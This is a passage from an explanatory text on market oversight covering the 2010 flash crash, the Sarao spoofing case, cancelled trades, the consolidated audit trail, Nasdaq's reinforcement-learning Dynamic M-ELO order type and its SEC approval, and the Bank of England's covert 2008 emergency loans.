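CME Group rejected the emphasis on the fund company's sale within a day. The 75,000 contracts were 1.3 percent of the 5.7 million that traded on 6 May, and less than 9 percent of volume while the algorithm was running. In the three and a half minutes before the low, when the price fell fastest, the company accounted for less than 5 percent of sales. It sold more than half of its contracts during the recovery. Other traders could not have known how much it planned to sell.

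These figures are compatible with the joint report's, but a share of volume is a poor measure of pressure on the price. Suppose a fund sells 50 contracts to a trading firm, and trading firms then pass each contract among themselves ten times. The fund accounts for only 9 percent of the total volume of 550, but it is the only one that has reduced its holdings, and someone must end up holding those 50 contracts. The actual fund's sale on 6 May produced the largest one-day change in position by any E-mini trader that year. By contrast, the combined net holdings of all the high-frequency traders and market makers never exceeded 6,000 contracts over the four days that Kirilenko and colleagues studied.

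The exchange's point about the last few minutes is stronger. Most sellers then were other traders, and the algorithm's rule cannot explain why they sold or why bids disappeared. Still, CME Group applied an uneven standard, and it had an interest in both of the conclusions it reached. It treated the rally that followed the pause as evidence that the pause had worked, but it would not treat the fall that followed the sale as evidence that the sale was to blame.

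Outsiders disputed even basic facts about the sale. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's algorithm had never sent orders meant to trade immediately against existing bids, which would make it a patient seller. This claim was specific enough to check against the fund's order records, and Menkveld and Yueshen found that half the orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price.

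### Were high-frequency traders to blame?

Many people suspected that high-frequency traders had caused the crash or had withdrawn from the market during it. Kirilenko and colleagues tested this with the exchange's account-level records for 3 to 6 May. They used the first three days to identify accounts that traded often, never built up large positions and kept returning to a similar level of holdings. They called the most active of these High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. In an early version of the study, only 16 of the more than 15,000 accounts that traded on 6 May were High Frequency Traders. Because the researchers fixed the groups beforehand, an account's behaviour during the crash could not affect how it was classified.

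The researchers then measured, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price. On ordinary days the high-frequency traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, and this relationship did not change during the crash. Market makers normally bought as the price fell and sold as it rose, but their pattern changed during the crash.

So the high-frequency traders did not suddenly change how they traded, but they may still have made the crash worse. In normal trading they took a disproportionate share of the last contracts on offer just before the price moved up. This does little damage when the order book is full, but it may do much more when 99 percent of the bids have gone. The study is also not fully independent of the official account, because all four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors and the joint report drew on their preliminary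 analysis.

Their data had another limit, which became important later. They contained completed trades, and an order that a trader cancels never becomes a trade.

### The charges against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from a house in west London. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before they trade. His software placed several large sell orders a little above the best offer and moved them whenever the price moved, so they almost never traded. Other traders could see a large quantity for sale and might lower their own prices. They could not see that it came from one person, because the exchange shows the quantity waiting at each price without names.

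By the government's account, these orders were worth between $170 million and $200 million on 6 May, as much as 29 percent of the sell side of the order book. The software changed or replaced them more than 19,000 times. The joint report had not mentioned Sarao, but the CFTC later said he was significantly responsible for an order imbalance that was one of the conditions behind the crash.

The timing counts against the theory that Sarao's orders caused the crash, because he switched the software off at about 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest part of the fall. He had also used similar methods on many days when the market didn't crash. The fund company's sale was about twenty times larger than his orders and consisted of real trades. Still, hours of false selling pressure might have driven buyers away before the fund started to sell, and they would not have come back as soon as the orders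 vanished. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin later reconstructed the order book and concluded that Sarao's orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash. They put more weight on the state of the market and the way the fund sold.

Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement. The plea did not establish what effect his spoofing had on the crash. His orders were probably, at most, a minor contribution in a market that was already fragile. It is more worrying for an auditor that a confident official reconstruction left out a trader whose orders had made up a large part of the visible book. Prosecutors also needed more than market data to prove intent, and they had emails in which he asked a programmer for software that would keep his orders from being filled.

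### Cancelling 20,000 trades

Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level. That evening, people at the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, also intervened by agreeing to cancel those trades.

The rules allowed exchanges to cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, with a guideline of 10 percent for events involving five or more securities. But exchanges could also choose a higher threshold (Federal Register, 2010). They chose 60 percent after the trades, when it was possible to work out who would gain.

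Suppose a share stood at $20.00 at 2:40 and soon returned to that price. One investor's stop order sold at $7.90, which is 60.5 percent below the reference price. The exchange cancels that sale, so the investor gets the shares back and the buyer loses a bargain. A second investor sold at $8.10, or 59.5 percent below. That sale stands, so the investor loses $11.90 a share and the buyer keeps the bargain.

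A market maker could lose money as well as a bargain when trades were canceled. If it bought at $7.90 and quickly resold at $11.00, the exchange would cancel the purchase but let the resale stand, because $11.00 is only 45 percent below $20.00. The market maker would then owe shares it did not have and need to buy them at about $20.00, losing $9.00 on each. Fear of this outcome gives a firm good reason to stop bidding in the next crash, when bids are scarcest. Firms told the joint report's investigators that uncertainty about cancellations affected their willingness to trade, and complained that the process behind the 60 percent threshold had not been transparent.

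The least explained intervention of the day was therefore a human decision. The officials who cancelled trades never gave a convincing reason for choosing 60 percent over 50 or 30, whereas Stop Logic followed a rule that traders could read in advance. In September 2010 the SEC approved fixed thresholds. When an event involves more than 20 stocks, exchanges now cancel trades at least 30 percent away from the reference price. In the example, this would undo both investors' sales and the market maker's resale. Price bands for individual stocks, adopted later, were meant to prevent most such trades.

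### 15 October 2014: a recovery without a pause

Four years later, a similar event occurred in the market for US government debt. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. on 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and then returned to about where it had been. A bond's yield falls when its price rises, so prices jumped and then dropped just as suddenly. Weak retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, but no news during those twelve minutes could account for the move.

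Five US authorities, including the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, published a joint staff report nine months later. They found that orders had thinned out beforehand, that dealers had widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and that firms using fast automated strategies had done more than half of the trading. They did not find a single cause, comparable to the fund company's sale, that could explain the rest of what happened.

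Investigators also noticed a good deal of self-trading, in which the same firm is both buyer and seller. A firm might do this to mislead others, or two of its algorithms might trade with each other by accident. The two cases look the same in a list of trades.

The Treasury episode also weakens the case for the five-second pause, because prices recovered within minutes without a halt in trading. But the two markets differ, and bids for Treasuries did not disappear as completely as bids for the E-mini had.

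### The consolidated audit trail

In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build a single database of orders and trades, called the consolidated audit trail. It became fully operational only in July 2024, fourteen years after the crash. The trail covers US shares and options. For each order it records when a broker received or created it, where the broker sent it, every change or cancellation, and any trade that resulted. Investigators can use codes to follow one customer across several brokers. The plan that the SEC approved in 2016 included an estimate of more than 58 billion records a day, and the actual number has been much higher.

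With this trail, staff could have reconstructed the share trading of 6 May far sooner. It would also show someone repeatedly moving and cancelling large orders for shares. But it does not cover futures, so it would contain neither the fund company's E-mini sale nor Sarao's orders. Brokers' clocks may also be off by up to 50 milliseconds, ten times as long as the final 6-point drop in the E-mini took.

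The trail also doesn't record why an algorithm acted. An order to sell 1,800 shares looks much the same whether it came from a 9 percent rule, a neural network or a person. In the invented case, investigators could see the pension fund's sale at $18.45, the unfilled order at $18.30 and the bids that market makers withdrew. They could also measure how quickly buyers returned after the pause, which would help them judge whether the pause had worked. They would not find the pause system's inputs, model version or calculations, and would have to get those from the exchange to replay the decision.

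The consolidated audit trail has become expensive and politically contested. The SEC estimated in 2016 that the trail would cost about $55.8 million a year to run, and the first budget for 2025 was more than four times that. Because of privacy objections, the SEC let the exchanges remove customers' names, addresses and birth years, so investigators must again use the old blue sheets to identify customers. Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reports that a federal court struck down the trail's funding method in July 2025 but delayed the effect of its ruling. The SEC then approved a two-year interim arrangement. In March 2026 it cut costs further, partly by shortening how long the trail must keep data, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026).

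On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed rescinding the rule that created the trail, as Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports. The SEC would own and run the database with money from Congress, and exchanges and brokers would keep reporting substantially the same data, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The public has until 25 January 2027 to comment.

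## An AI order type the US regulator approved

In September 2023 the SEC allowed Nasdaq to let a neural network change a trading rule while the market is open. The network sets how many thousandths of a second certain orders must wait before they can trade. Nasdaq (2023) announced the result, Dynamic M-ELO, as the first AI-powered order type on an exchange. The stakes are far lower than in a trading halt, but the SEC had to decide whether an exchange may use a rule that nobody fully understands, and it published its reasons.

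### Why an investor would agree to wait

The Midpoint Extended Life Order, or M-ELO, lets investors trade at the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer across all US exchanges, without showing their orders to anyone. A fund that buys the engineering company's shares at their midpoint of $20.02 pays 2 cents a share less than the best offer, and the seller gets 2 cents more than the best bid.

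The fund risks trading with a faster firm that knows the price is about to move. Suppose someone has just sold heavily on another exchange, and the midpoint will drop to $19.97 within a few milliseconds. A firm that sees this first could sell to the fund at $20.02, and the fund would have overpaid by 5 cents. Traders call this adverse selection. M-ELO makes each side wait before it can trade. By the time the fast firm's order becomes eligible, the midpoint is probably already $19.97, and the trade takes place at that price.

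Waiting can also prevent trades. Brokers' software keeps moving orders between exchanges, so a compatible buyer and seller can miss each other if one leaves before the wait is over. Nasdaq judges the balance between the benefits of waiting and the missed trades by using the fill rate and the mark-out. The fill rate is the share of an order that gets traded, so a fund that wants 10,000 shares and gets 1,000 has a fill rate of 10 percent. The mark-out is the difference between the price of a trade and the midpoint a short time later. If the fund buys at $20.02 and the midpoint is $20.01 a second later, the mark-out is 1 cent, or about 5 basis points (hundredths of a percent).

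When Nasdaq launched M-ELO in 2018, the wait was half a second. Customers found that too long for busy shares, so in 2020 Nasdaq cut it to 10 milliseconds by changing one number in its rulebook. It had calculated from past trades that the cut would change mark-outs by only 0.10 basis points on average. Daily M-ELO volume rose from about eight million shares to more than 15 million within two weeks, according to Markets Media's *Nasdaq's M-ELO Order Enhancement Shows Early Returns* (2020).

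### How the network sets the wait

The SEC's approval order, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2023), contains Nasdaq's description of the new system and the regulator's findings. Every share starts the day at 9:30 a.m. with a wait of 1.25 milliseconds. Every 30 seconds after that, the network leaves each share's wait unchanged or raises or lowers it by 0.25 or 0.50 milliseconds. In normal conditions the wait must stay between 0.25 and 2.50 milliseconds.

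Suppose the network cuts the wait for the engineering company by 0.50 milliseconds at 9:30:30. An order that arrives at 9:30:45 then waits 0.75 milliseconds. Even if the network immediately began raising the wait, it would need four steps, or two minutes, to reach the maximum of 2.50 milliseconds. A change also applies to orders that are already waiting, because otherwise a newer order with a shorter wait could overtake them. If an order is 1 millisecond into a 2-millisecond wait when the network cuts the wait to 1.5 milliseconds, the order becomes eligible 0.5 milliseconds later.

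The network uses 142 inputs, including the size of recent trades, the gap between bid and offer, how much prices have varied, and how many firms are placing M-ELO orders to buy or sell. Some inputs cover the last 30 seconds and others the last five days.

Nasdaq's developers describe the training in a white paper by Kafkes, Puig Ruiz and colleagues (2022), in *Applying Artificial Intelligence & Reinforcement Learning Methods Towards Improving Execution Outcomes*. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward towards a numerical goal. The network practised on a simulated version of the M-ELO market, at first changing the wait at random and then increasingly choosing changes that had scored well. It learned to estimate the future score that each of the five actions would bring, with near-term results counting for more. In use, it takes the action with the highest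 estimate. In outline, the score was:

score = λ × (mark-out gain over a fixed 10 ms wait) + (1 − λ) × (fill-rate gain over a fixed 10 ms wait)

The weight λ determines how much price protection is worth giving up for an extra fill. A higher value favours longer waits. Kafkes and colleagues call it a design factor and give no figure for it. So a person made the system's main value judgement before training began. The value chosen is secret, but that person could presumably explain the choice.

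### A readable rule for unstable prices

A fixed rule overrides the network when a share's price becomes unusually unstable. Each time the best bid or offer changes, the system finds the highest and lowest midpoints of the past three seconds. If the range between them exceeds a threshold for that share, the system raises the wait to 12 milliseconds for the next 750 milliseconds. The threshold is the range that would have classed the share as unstable for as close as possible to 1 percent of the previous trading day.

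In Nasdaq's own example, the wait for a share is 1.5 milliseconds at 11:10:04. Over the past three seconds the midpoint has been as high as $10.05 and as low as $10.00:

range = $10.05 − $10.00 = $0.05

threshold from the previous day = $0.03

Since $0.05 is more than $0.03, the wait rises to 12 milliseconds. Five milliseconds later the bid or offer changes again and the range is still too wide, so the 750-millisecond period restarts. The next two changes both have ranges below $0.03, so the override ends 755 milliseconds after it began and the wait returns to 1.5 milliseconds.

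Anyone with the public quotes could retrace this. The threshold comes from the day before, so a share that swings far more today than yesterday may spend much more than 1 percent of the day under the override. In a crash like that of May 2010, the fixed rule would probably apply much of the time. The system also falls back on 12 milliseconds after a trading halt and whenever the network fails to send a signal.

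### "Not readily intelligible"

The network is small by current AI standards, with a little over 35,000 learned parameters. Kafkes and colleagues tried to explain it by changing one input at a time while holding the others fixed. Raising any of 27 inputs tended to lengthen the wait, and raising any of 25 others tended to shorten it. For the remaining 90 inputs, the effect on the wait had no simple direction.

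Some of the tendencies make sense. More variable prices and wider gaps between bid and offer lengthen the wait, while larger trades shorten it. But it is odd that the wait gets longer when more firms place M-ELO sell orders and shorter when more firms place buy orders, because M-ELO is meant to protect both sides equally. The network may have picked this up from its training data, which came from a quarter when US share prices fell. The white paper doesn't discuss the difference between buy and sell orders.

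This is a partial global explanation. For local explanations, the developers estimated each input's contribution in two individual decisions. But as they point out, the contributions add up to the estimated value of the winning action, not to the choice itself. If "shorten by 0.25" scores 0.80 and "no change" scores 0.79, an explanation of the 0.80 may fit the 0.79 almost as well.

The SEC accepted that the explanation was incomplete. Its own findings described the network as so complex that its full details are mostly "not readily intelligible", and said that even Nasdaq would find it immensely difficult to predict the exact wait for a given share at a given moment. SEC staff, who approved the order type on the Commission's behalf, still concluded that the public had enough information to understand the order type's design, operation and limits.

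### What the simulation found

Nasdaq trained the network on data from the first quarter of 2022 for 380 of the 6,257 shares that traded through M-ELO. These shares accounted for about 67 percent of M-ELO volume. The simulation replayed the orders that firms had sent and estimated when each firm would have cancelled under a different wait, based on how that firm usually behaved in that share at that time of day. It did not model firms sending different orders because the wait had changed.

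Compared with a fixed wait of 10 milliseconds, fill rates rose by 20.3 percent and mark-outs fell by 11.4 percent. The developers tested each version of the network only on days later than those it had trained on, which is a sensible guard against a system that merely memorises the past. But the averages hide large differences between shares:

| | Mark-out improvement | Fill-rate improvement | Combined |
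|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 11.4% | 20.3% | 31.7% |
| 25th percentile | −1.1% | 6.8% | 8.0% |
| Median | 3.8% | 11.8% | 18.4% |
| 75th percentile | 19.6% | 18.0% | 38.6% |

The average gain in fill rates is higher than the 75th percentile, so fewer than a quarter of the shares gained as much as the average. Mark-outs got worse for at least a quarter of the shares.

Nasdaq added the two averages together and advertised an improvement of 31.7 percent. The sum has no clear meaning, because the two percentages measure different things. Suppose a fund wants to buy 10,000 shares at $20.02 and used to get 1,000 of them, with an average mark-out of 1 basis point. A 20.3 percent gain in the fill rate brings it 203 more shares, each 2 cents cheaper than the best offer, which is worth $4.06. An 11.4 percent cut in the mark-out on the original 1,000 shares is worth about 23 cents. The sum gives a percentage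 point of each the same weight. Few cautious investors would want a network that raised fill rates by 60 percent and made mark-outs 28.3 percent worse, but it would also score 31.7.

Parts of the white paper are also inconsistent. It gives the combined gain as 31.1 percent in one place and 31.7 in another. It reports that the network changed the wait about 18 percent of the time but left it alone only three-fifths of the time. It cites "high RMSE values" as evidence that the simulation matched real trading, although a high RMSE means a large error. The developers probably meant a correlation. They define the mark-out as a positive number that should be as small as possible, yet their printed formula for the training score rises with the mark-out. These may all be errors in the writing rather than the work. Still, the white paper was the main evidence for approval, and traders did not have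 the order records needed to reproduce its results.

### What did the learning add?

The comparison with a fixed 10-millisecond wait makes the network look better than it is. In normal conditions, every wait the network can choose is at most a quarter as long, and shorter waits tend to fill more orders however an exchange chooses them.

Kafkes and colleagues also ran fairer comparisons, against shorter fixed waits and against a timer that switched at random between the permitted values. The network beat every fixed wait except the shortest on the combined score. A constant wait of 0.25 milliseconds filled more orders than the network but had worse mark-outs. So a rule that can be stated in one sentence did better than the network by the measure Nasdaq advertised.

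The results for the random timer appear only in a chart. R. T. Leuchtkafer, a critic who wrote 12 of the 19 letters in the SEC's file on the order type, reads it as showing that fill rates improved by about 22 percent and the combined score by about 10 percent. Leuchtkafer is right that random short waits also did well, since they filled at least as many orders as the network did. But if the combined score is a simple sum, the random timer must have made mark-outs about 12 percent worse, whereas the network made them 11.4 percent better. In the simulation, shorter waits produced the extra fills, and the learning contributed steadier prices after each trade.

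Joseph Saluzzi of the broker Themis Trading asked the SEC whether all this complexity was necessary. The white paper gives some reason to think it helped, but a simpler formula without the network, which lengthened the wait when prices became volatile, might have achieved much of the same benefit. The developers did not report testing one.

### Conditions in place of an explanation

Nobody can give a participant the reason for a particular wait. The SEC instead relied on a set of limits and promises:

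| Condition | What Nasdaq undertook |
|---|---|
| Fixed bounds | Waits of 0.25 to 2.50 ms, changing by at most 0.50 ms at a time, or 12 ms when prices are unstable |
| Approval for structural changes | Permission before changing the inputs, range, steps, timing or override, but not before retraining changes the weight of each input |
| Weekly retraining | Only outside market hours, with the new version discarded if it does worse on fill rates and mark-outs |
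| Stored versions | Copies of every past model, available to the SEC on request |
| Published statistics | Monthly fill rates and mark-outs, and how often waits change |
| Alerts | Advance notice if retraining should change either measure by 10 percent or more |
| Voluntary use | Freedom to choose another order type or another exchange |

The fixed bounds provide most of the safety, and the SEC singled them out in finding that the order type protects investors. In normal conditions, the wait the network chooses can be off by no more than 2.25 milliseconds. M-ELO was also a very small part of the market, handling about $625 million a day in July 2023, or 0.12 percent of US share trading by value.

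Complexity even helped Nasdaq's case on one point. The regulator agreed that a trader would find it hard to manipulate a wait that depends on 142 inputs, many drawn from the whole market, and would gain little by doing so.

Some of the other conditions are looser than they look. If each weekly retraining raised fill rates by 5 percent, too little to require an alert, the rates would be 63 percent higher after ten weeks and traders would never have received notice. Nasdaq also did not expressly promise to store the inputs behind each decision along with the models, though it could probably rebuild most of those inputs from its records of orders and quotes.

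Using Dynamic M-ELO is voluntary, which protects funds because any that dislike it can send their orders elsewhere. A trading pause would not offer that protection. The pension fund that sold at $18.45, for example, could not opt out of the pause that followed.

Public comments improved Nasdaq's proposal. After critics complained that Nasdaq had named only some of the inputs, it published all 142 and later rewrote the descriptions in plainer language. It also clarified whether the network would be retrained daily or weekly, and tested whether the network favoured particular firms.

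### May an exchange use a rule that changes itself?

Under US law an exchange brings together the orders of many buyers and sellers using "established, non-discretionary methods". The SEC adopted this test in 1998 to separate exchanges from brokers. Staff on a broker's block-trading desk, for example, use discretion when they decide whom to approach about a large order and sometimes take part of it themselves. An exchange has to follow procedures that its users know about in advance.

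Leuchtkafer argued that Dynamic M-ELO fails this test. After retraining, the network could set a different wait for the same order in August than in May, even in identical market conditions. Nasdaq chooses the data, the goal and the permitted actions, and the system then alters a term of the customer's order. Leuchtkafer considered this closer to a broker's judgement than to an exchange's rules, which should be fully disclosed and always give the same result.

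Nasdaq replied that the system follows "a mathematical algorithm from which it cannot deviate". Between retrainings, the same inputs always produce the same wait. Nasdaq added that exchanges already use random timers to settle some races between orders, and that nobody thinks this makes them brokers. The SEC sided with Nasdaq, reasoning that the procedures are in place before each trading day begins, so Nasdaq has no flexibility in how it handles an individual order. The SEC also reasoned that the weekly changes need no separate approval because the published goals and limits already imply them.

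The regulator and Leuchtkafer define discretion differently. The regulator means the power of people at the exchange to treat one order differently from another as they see fit. Leuchtkafer calls a method discretionary if its users can't tell what it will do. The regulator's reading serves the main purpose of the test, which is to stop an exchange from playing favourites, but it places few demands on the method itself. As Leuchtkafer has since objected, a timer that picked every wait at random would also pass. The system that paused trading at 10:41 would pass too, on this point at least, because it gave the same instruction each time the exchange reran it.

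Leuchtkafer also cited the regulator's precedents. A rival exchange, IEX, has order types that protect investors from the same kind of fast trader by using a published formula to signal when a quote is about to change. When the SEC approved them in 2016 and 2020, it stressed that the conditions were written into IEX's rules, so any participant could recreate the result independently. Nobody outside Nasdaq can recreate the results of Dynamic M-ELO.

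The SEC answered in a footnote that it judges each proposal on its own facts, and that the detail in IEX's rulebook does not determine how much Nasdaq must provide. It did not explain there why the ability to recreate a rule had mattered before but no longer did.

Recreating a decision does not require understanding it. The network's 35,000 numbers would fit in a small file, and a trader who had that file and the inputs could run the network and get the same waiting time. Traders can't do this because Nasdaq keeps the trained network private and some of the inputs come from hidden orders. So Dynamic M-ELO fell short of the IEX standard because of secrecy, and would have done so even if the network had been easy to understand.

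### Small firms, and trades with a winner and a loser

US law also forbids exchange rules that discriminate unfairly between customers or brokers. Nasdaq compared simulated results for the firms that accounted for more than 95 percent of M-ELO activity, and reported that all of them had gained in both fill rates and mark-outs. It left out the other firms because they had placed so few orders that they might distort the results.

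Leuchtkafer objected that the missing firms might be different in kind, and that Nasdaq had not explained how it measured activity. If it had counted orders, a firm that placed a few very large ones could have been excluded. Nasdaq then examined the excluded firms. Their results varied more, but each had the same or a better fill rate in the simulation. The SEC's summary of this test gives no comparable result for mark-outs. The SEC accepted Nasdaq's conclusion that there was no bias, and reported no test of its own.

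Mark-outs are harder to judge for fairness because they are zero-sum on any single trade. If the fund buys from an insurer at $20.02 and the midpoint moves to $20.03, the fund is 1 cent a share better off and the insurer 1 cent worse off. No waiting time can improve the mark-out for both. Leuchtkafer concluded that by affecting when two orders meet, Nasdaq's network can leave one investor worse off than if Nasdaq had not intervened.

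Nasdaq's definition avoids the problem by counting any price movement after a trade as bad, regardless of direction, although Kafkes and colleagues acknowledge that one side's gain is generally the other side's loss. Suppose the average movement falls by 11.4 percent, from 1 cent to 0.886 cents. Each investor then faces smaller surprises, and a fast trader has less to gain from a slow one. But the gains and losses still cancel out, so buyers and sellers as a group save no money.

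The definition also affects the test for bias. All the tested firms could improve at once because Nasdaq counted only the size of each move. If it had counted gains and losses separately, they could all have improved only at the expense of firms outside the test. An auditor checking whether the network favours anyone would need to know how much each firm gained or lost on its trades under the old wait and the new one. Nasdaq's filing does not include these figures, and the SEC's findings do not discuss the problem that one firm's gain is another's loss.

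### After the launch in 2024

Nasdaq began rolling out Dynamic M-ELO in April 2024 and finished in mid-May. Its own monthly reports allow a first comparison with March, the last full month of the fixed wait:

| Order size (shares) | Fill rate, March 2024 | Fill rate, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 86.0% | 80.0% |
| 101–250 | 70.6% | 65.3% |
| 251–500 | 62.6% | 59.5% |
| 501–1,000 | 51.2% | 47.1% |
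| 1,001–2,000 | 41.3% | 36.5% |
| 2,001–5,000 | 26.3% | 24.5% |
| Over 5,000 | 10.9% | 10.3% |

Fill rates fell in every group. If the simulated gain of 20.3 percent had applied to the largest orders, their fill rate would have risen from 10.9 to about 13.1 percent. Mark-outs worsened in six of the eight size groups that Nasdaq reports, stayed the same in one and improved for the smallest trades.

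These figures count against Nasdaq's forecast, but they don't prove that the network made trading worse. They compare two single months, and Nasdaq was still converting shares during the first half of May. The mark-outs changed by only 0.1 or 0.2 basis points in most groups, and Nasdaq rounds them to the nearest tenth. Fill rates can also fall while investors trade more. If firms send orders for 1,000 shares and trade 500, the fill rate is 50 percent. If a shorter wait encourages them to send orders for 1,500 and they trade 700, it drops to about 47 percent. The simulation could not have predicted this change in behaviour, because it replayed orders that firms had sent under the old wait. Market turbulence is a less likely explanation, since the VIX, a common measure of expected swings in share prices, had almost the same range in both months.

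Leuchtkafer suggested that the network might have performed poorly because Nasdaq had trained it on 380 shares and then used it on thousands of very different ones. Leuchtkafer also noticed two departures from the conditions of approval. Nasdaq had promised to publish how often the waits change, but the May report left this out. Nasdaq had also told traders that in the second half of May, shares that were newly listed or affected by a corporate event such as a share split might go back to the old 10-millisecond wait. The approved rule allowed only waits of 0.25 to 2.50 milliseconds or of 12 milliseconds, and Leuchtkafer could find no filing that permitted 10. Nasdaq may have had a good reason, since a share split can distort five-day statistics and a longer wait is the cautious choice. Even so, it seems to have gone outside the numerical limits within weeks of the launch, and those limits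 were the regulator's main assurance that an unreadable network could do little harm.

The SEC's file contains seven letters from Leuchtkafer between June 2024 and January 2025, and none from Nasdaq after 6 September 2023, the day before the approval. It does not show whether Nasdaq has since improved the network, or whether the order type was still running in 2026.

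## Covert emergency loans and constructive ambiguity

In autumn 2008 the Bank of England lent more than £60 billion to two failing banks and kept the loans secret for almost 14 months. Its officials could have given their reasons at any time, whereas Nasdaq could not explain a particular wait even if it wanted to.

### Why central banks lend to banks in trouble

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at once and lends most of the money for years. If too many customers want their cash on the same day, the bank can run out even though its loans are sound. Selling the loans quickly brings a low price, which can turn a shortage of cash into a loss. A central bank can prevent this by lending the bank cash, with those loans as collateral, until the panic passes. Economists call the central bank the lender of last resort because it lends to solvent institutions that cannot borrow elsewhere.

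The doctrine owes much to the Bank of England's refusal to rescue the finance house Overend Gurney in 1866, which set off a widespread panic (Danielsson, 2026, *Bailouts*). Seven years later, in *Lombard Street*, the journalist Walter Bagehot argued that in a panic the Bank should lend freely, at a very high interest rate, against any good security, and that it should announce this policy in advance. Depositors have less reason to run if they know their bank can always borrow.

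Central banks later departed from Bagehot's openness in two ways. They often hide individual loans, because depositors who learned of one would see that the borrower is in trouble and might start the run that the loan was meant to prevent. They also stay vague about whether they will help in future. This vagueness, called constructive ambiguity, is meant to limit moral hazard, since a bank that is sure of rescue has less reason to be careful.

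A central bank can adopt either policy without the other. It could publish exact conditions for its loans but hide who had borrowed, or refuse to discuss future loans but name each borrower on the day of the loan. The two policies can even conflict. *Review of the Bank of England's Provision of Emergency Liquidity Assistance* (Plenderleith, 2012), the main account of the 2008 loans, counts the embarrassment of needing such a loan as an important safeguard against moral hazard, and secrecy postpones that embarrassment.

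### The case for helping only some of the time

Suppose a bank is worth £200 million to its owners, who lose all of it if the bank runs out of cash and nobody rescues it. Safe lending earns £10 million a year, with a 2 percent chance of running out of cash. Risky lending earns £20 million, with a 12 percent chance. If p is the chance of rescue, the owners can expect, in millions of pounds:

safe lending = 10 − 0.02 × (1 − p) × 200

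risky lending = 20 − 0.12 × (1 − p) × 200

| Chance of rescue | Safe lending | Risky lending | Owners prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | −4.0 | Safe |
| 40% | 7.6 | 5.6 | Safe |
| 60% | 8.4 | 10.4 | Risky |
| 100% | 10.0 | 20.0 | Risky |

The owners switch to risky lending once the chance of rescue passes 50 percent. With 100 such banks and a central bank that never helps, the owners lend safely and an average of two banks fail each year. If the central bank helps 40 percent of the time, they still lend safely, and only 1.2 fail. If it always helps, none fail, but 12 need rescuing every year.

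Helping 40 percent of the time costs society less than never helping, as long as a failure costs more than a rescue. It also costs less than always helping, unless a failure costs more than about nine times as much as a rescue. Above that ratio, the 12 rescues that result from always helping cost less than the 0.8 rescues and 1.2 failures that result from helping 40 percent of the time.

In *Optimal Bail-Out, Conditionality and Creative Ambiguity*, Freixas (1999) reached a similar result with a fuller model, in which a rescue also protects lenders whom deposit insurance does not cover. If the central bank can commit in advance, its best policy is either to rescue a bank every time or to rescue it with some probability (a mixed strategy). Rescuing every time is best when a failure would cost society too much. Otherwise, a bank usually qualifies for a possible rescue only if it has little uninsured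 debt. That condition can reverse when uninsured lenders watch the bank closely, because their scrutiny is worth encouraging.

Other models also support ambiguity. Huang and Goodhart (1999) found in *A Model of the Lender of Last Resort* that a central bank worried mainly about contagion between banks is too willing to rescue them, and banks take more risk as a result. *A dynamic analysis of bank bailouts and constructive ambiguity* finds that a mixed strategy leads the bank to hold more capital and cash than the minimum, unless holding them is too expensive.

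These results support uncertainty about each rescue, but not necessarily vagueness about the policy. In the example, a central bank could announce that it would help 40 percent of the time, draw lots in public, and get the same prudent behaviour. Freixas makes a related criticism of central bankers' argument that announcing a policy would encourage banks to take more risk. If banks form rational expectations, they will estimate their chances of rescue with or without an announcement.

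### When everyone expects a rescue

A promise to help only sometimes is hard to keep. Refusing to help a bank that has run out of cash cannot undo the risks it has already taken. If its failure would cost more than a rescue, the central bank will want to rescue it, and will want to do the same next time. In Freixas's model, a central bank that cannot commit itself behaves this way, and banks arrange their funding to take advantage.

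Outsiders can also look at how authorities have treated failing banks in the past. Freixas cites a study by Goodhart and Schoenmaker of 104 failing banks around the world, of which the authorities rescued 73 and liquidated 31. The chance of rescue was about 70 percent, and large banks could reasonably expect better odds. In the example, a bank that put its chance at 95 percent would expect £18.8 million from risky lending and £9.8 million from safe lending. Ambiguity would mainly restrain small banks, whose failure matters least.

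Russell, writing about Canada, likewise argues that banks that think themselves too big to fail expect help well before failure is close. Option prices offer some evidence. Ngo and Puente-Moncayo, in *What Can Volatility Smiles Tell Us About the Too Big to Fail Problem?*, used them to measure how much investors feared a very large loss at each US bank. After the financial crisis this fear rose persistently, except for the banks that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 had designated as systemically important. They think the label strengthened investors' belief that the government would save those banks. Stricter rules might also explain the difference, if they made the largest banks safer.

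Plenderleith concedes that the crisis may have diluted constructive ambiguity, but still considers it essential for loans outside the Bank of England's published schemes. Such loans are now a smaller part of what the Bank does. Much of the help it once gave at its discretion is now available on demand to banks that meet published conditions, which is closer to what Bagehot wanted.

### The loans to HBOS and RBS

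The Bank had recently seen a leak lead to a bank run. In September 2007 it agreed to support Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, and planned to announce this itself. The news got out the evening before the planned announcement, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

A year later the US investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and HBOS and Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), two of Britain's largest banks, struggled to borrow. The Bank began lending to HBOS on 1 October 2008 and to RBS on 7 October. It mostly lent them Treasury bills, which a bank can easily sell for cash, and in exchange took mortgages and other loans that were much harder to sell. It charged a fee of 2 percent. It also lent RBS up to $25 billion in US currency.

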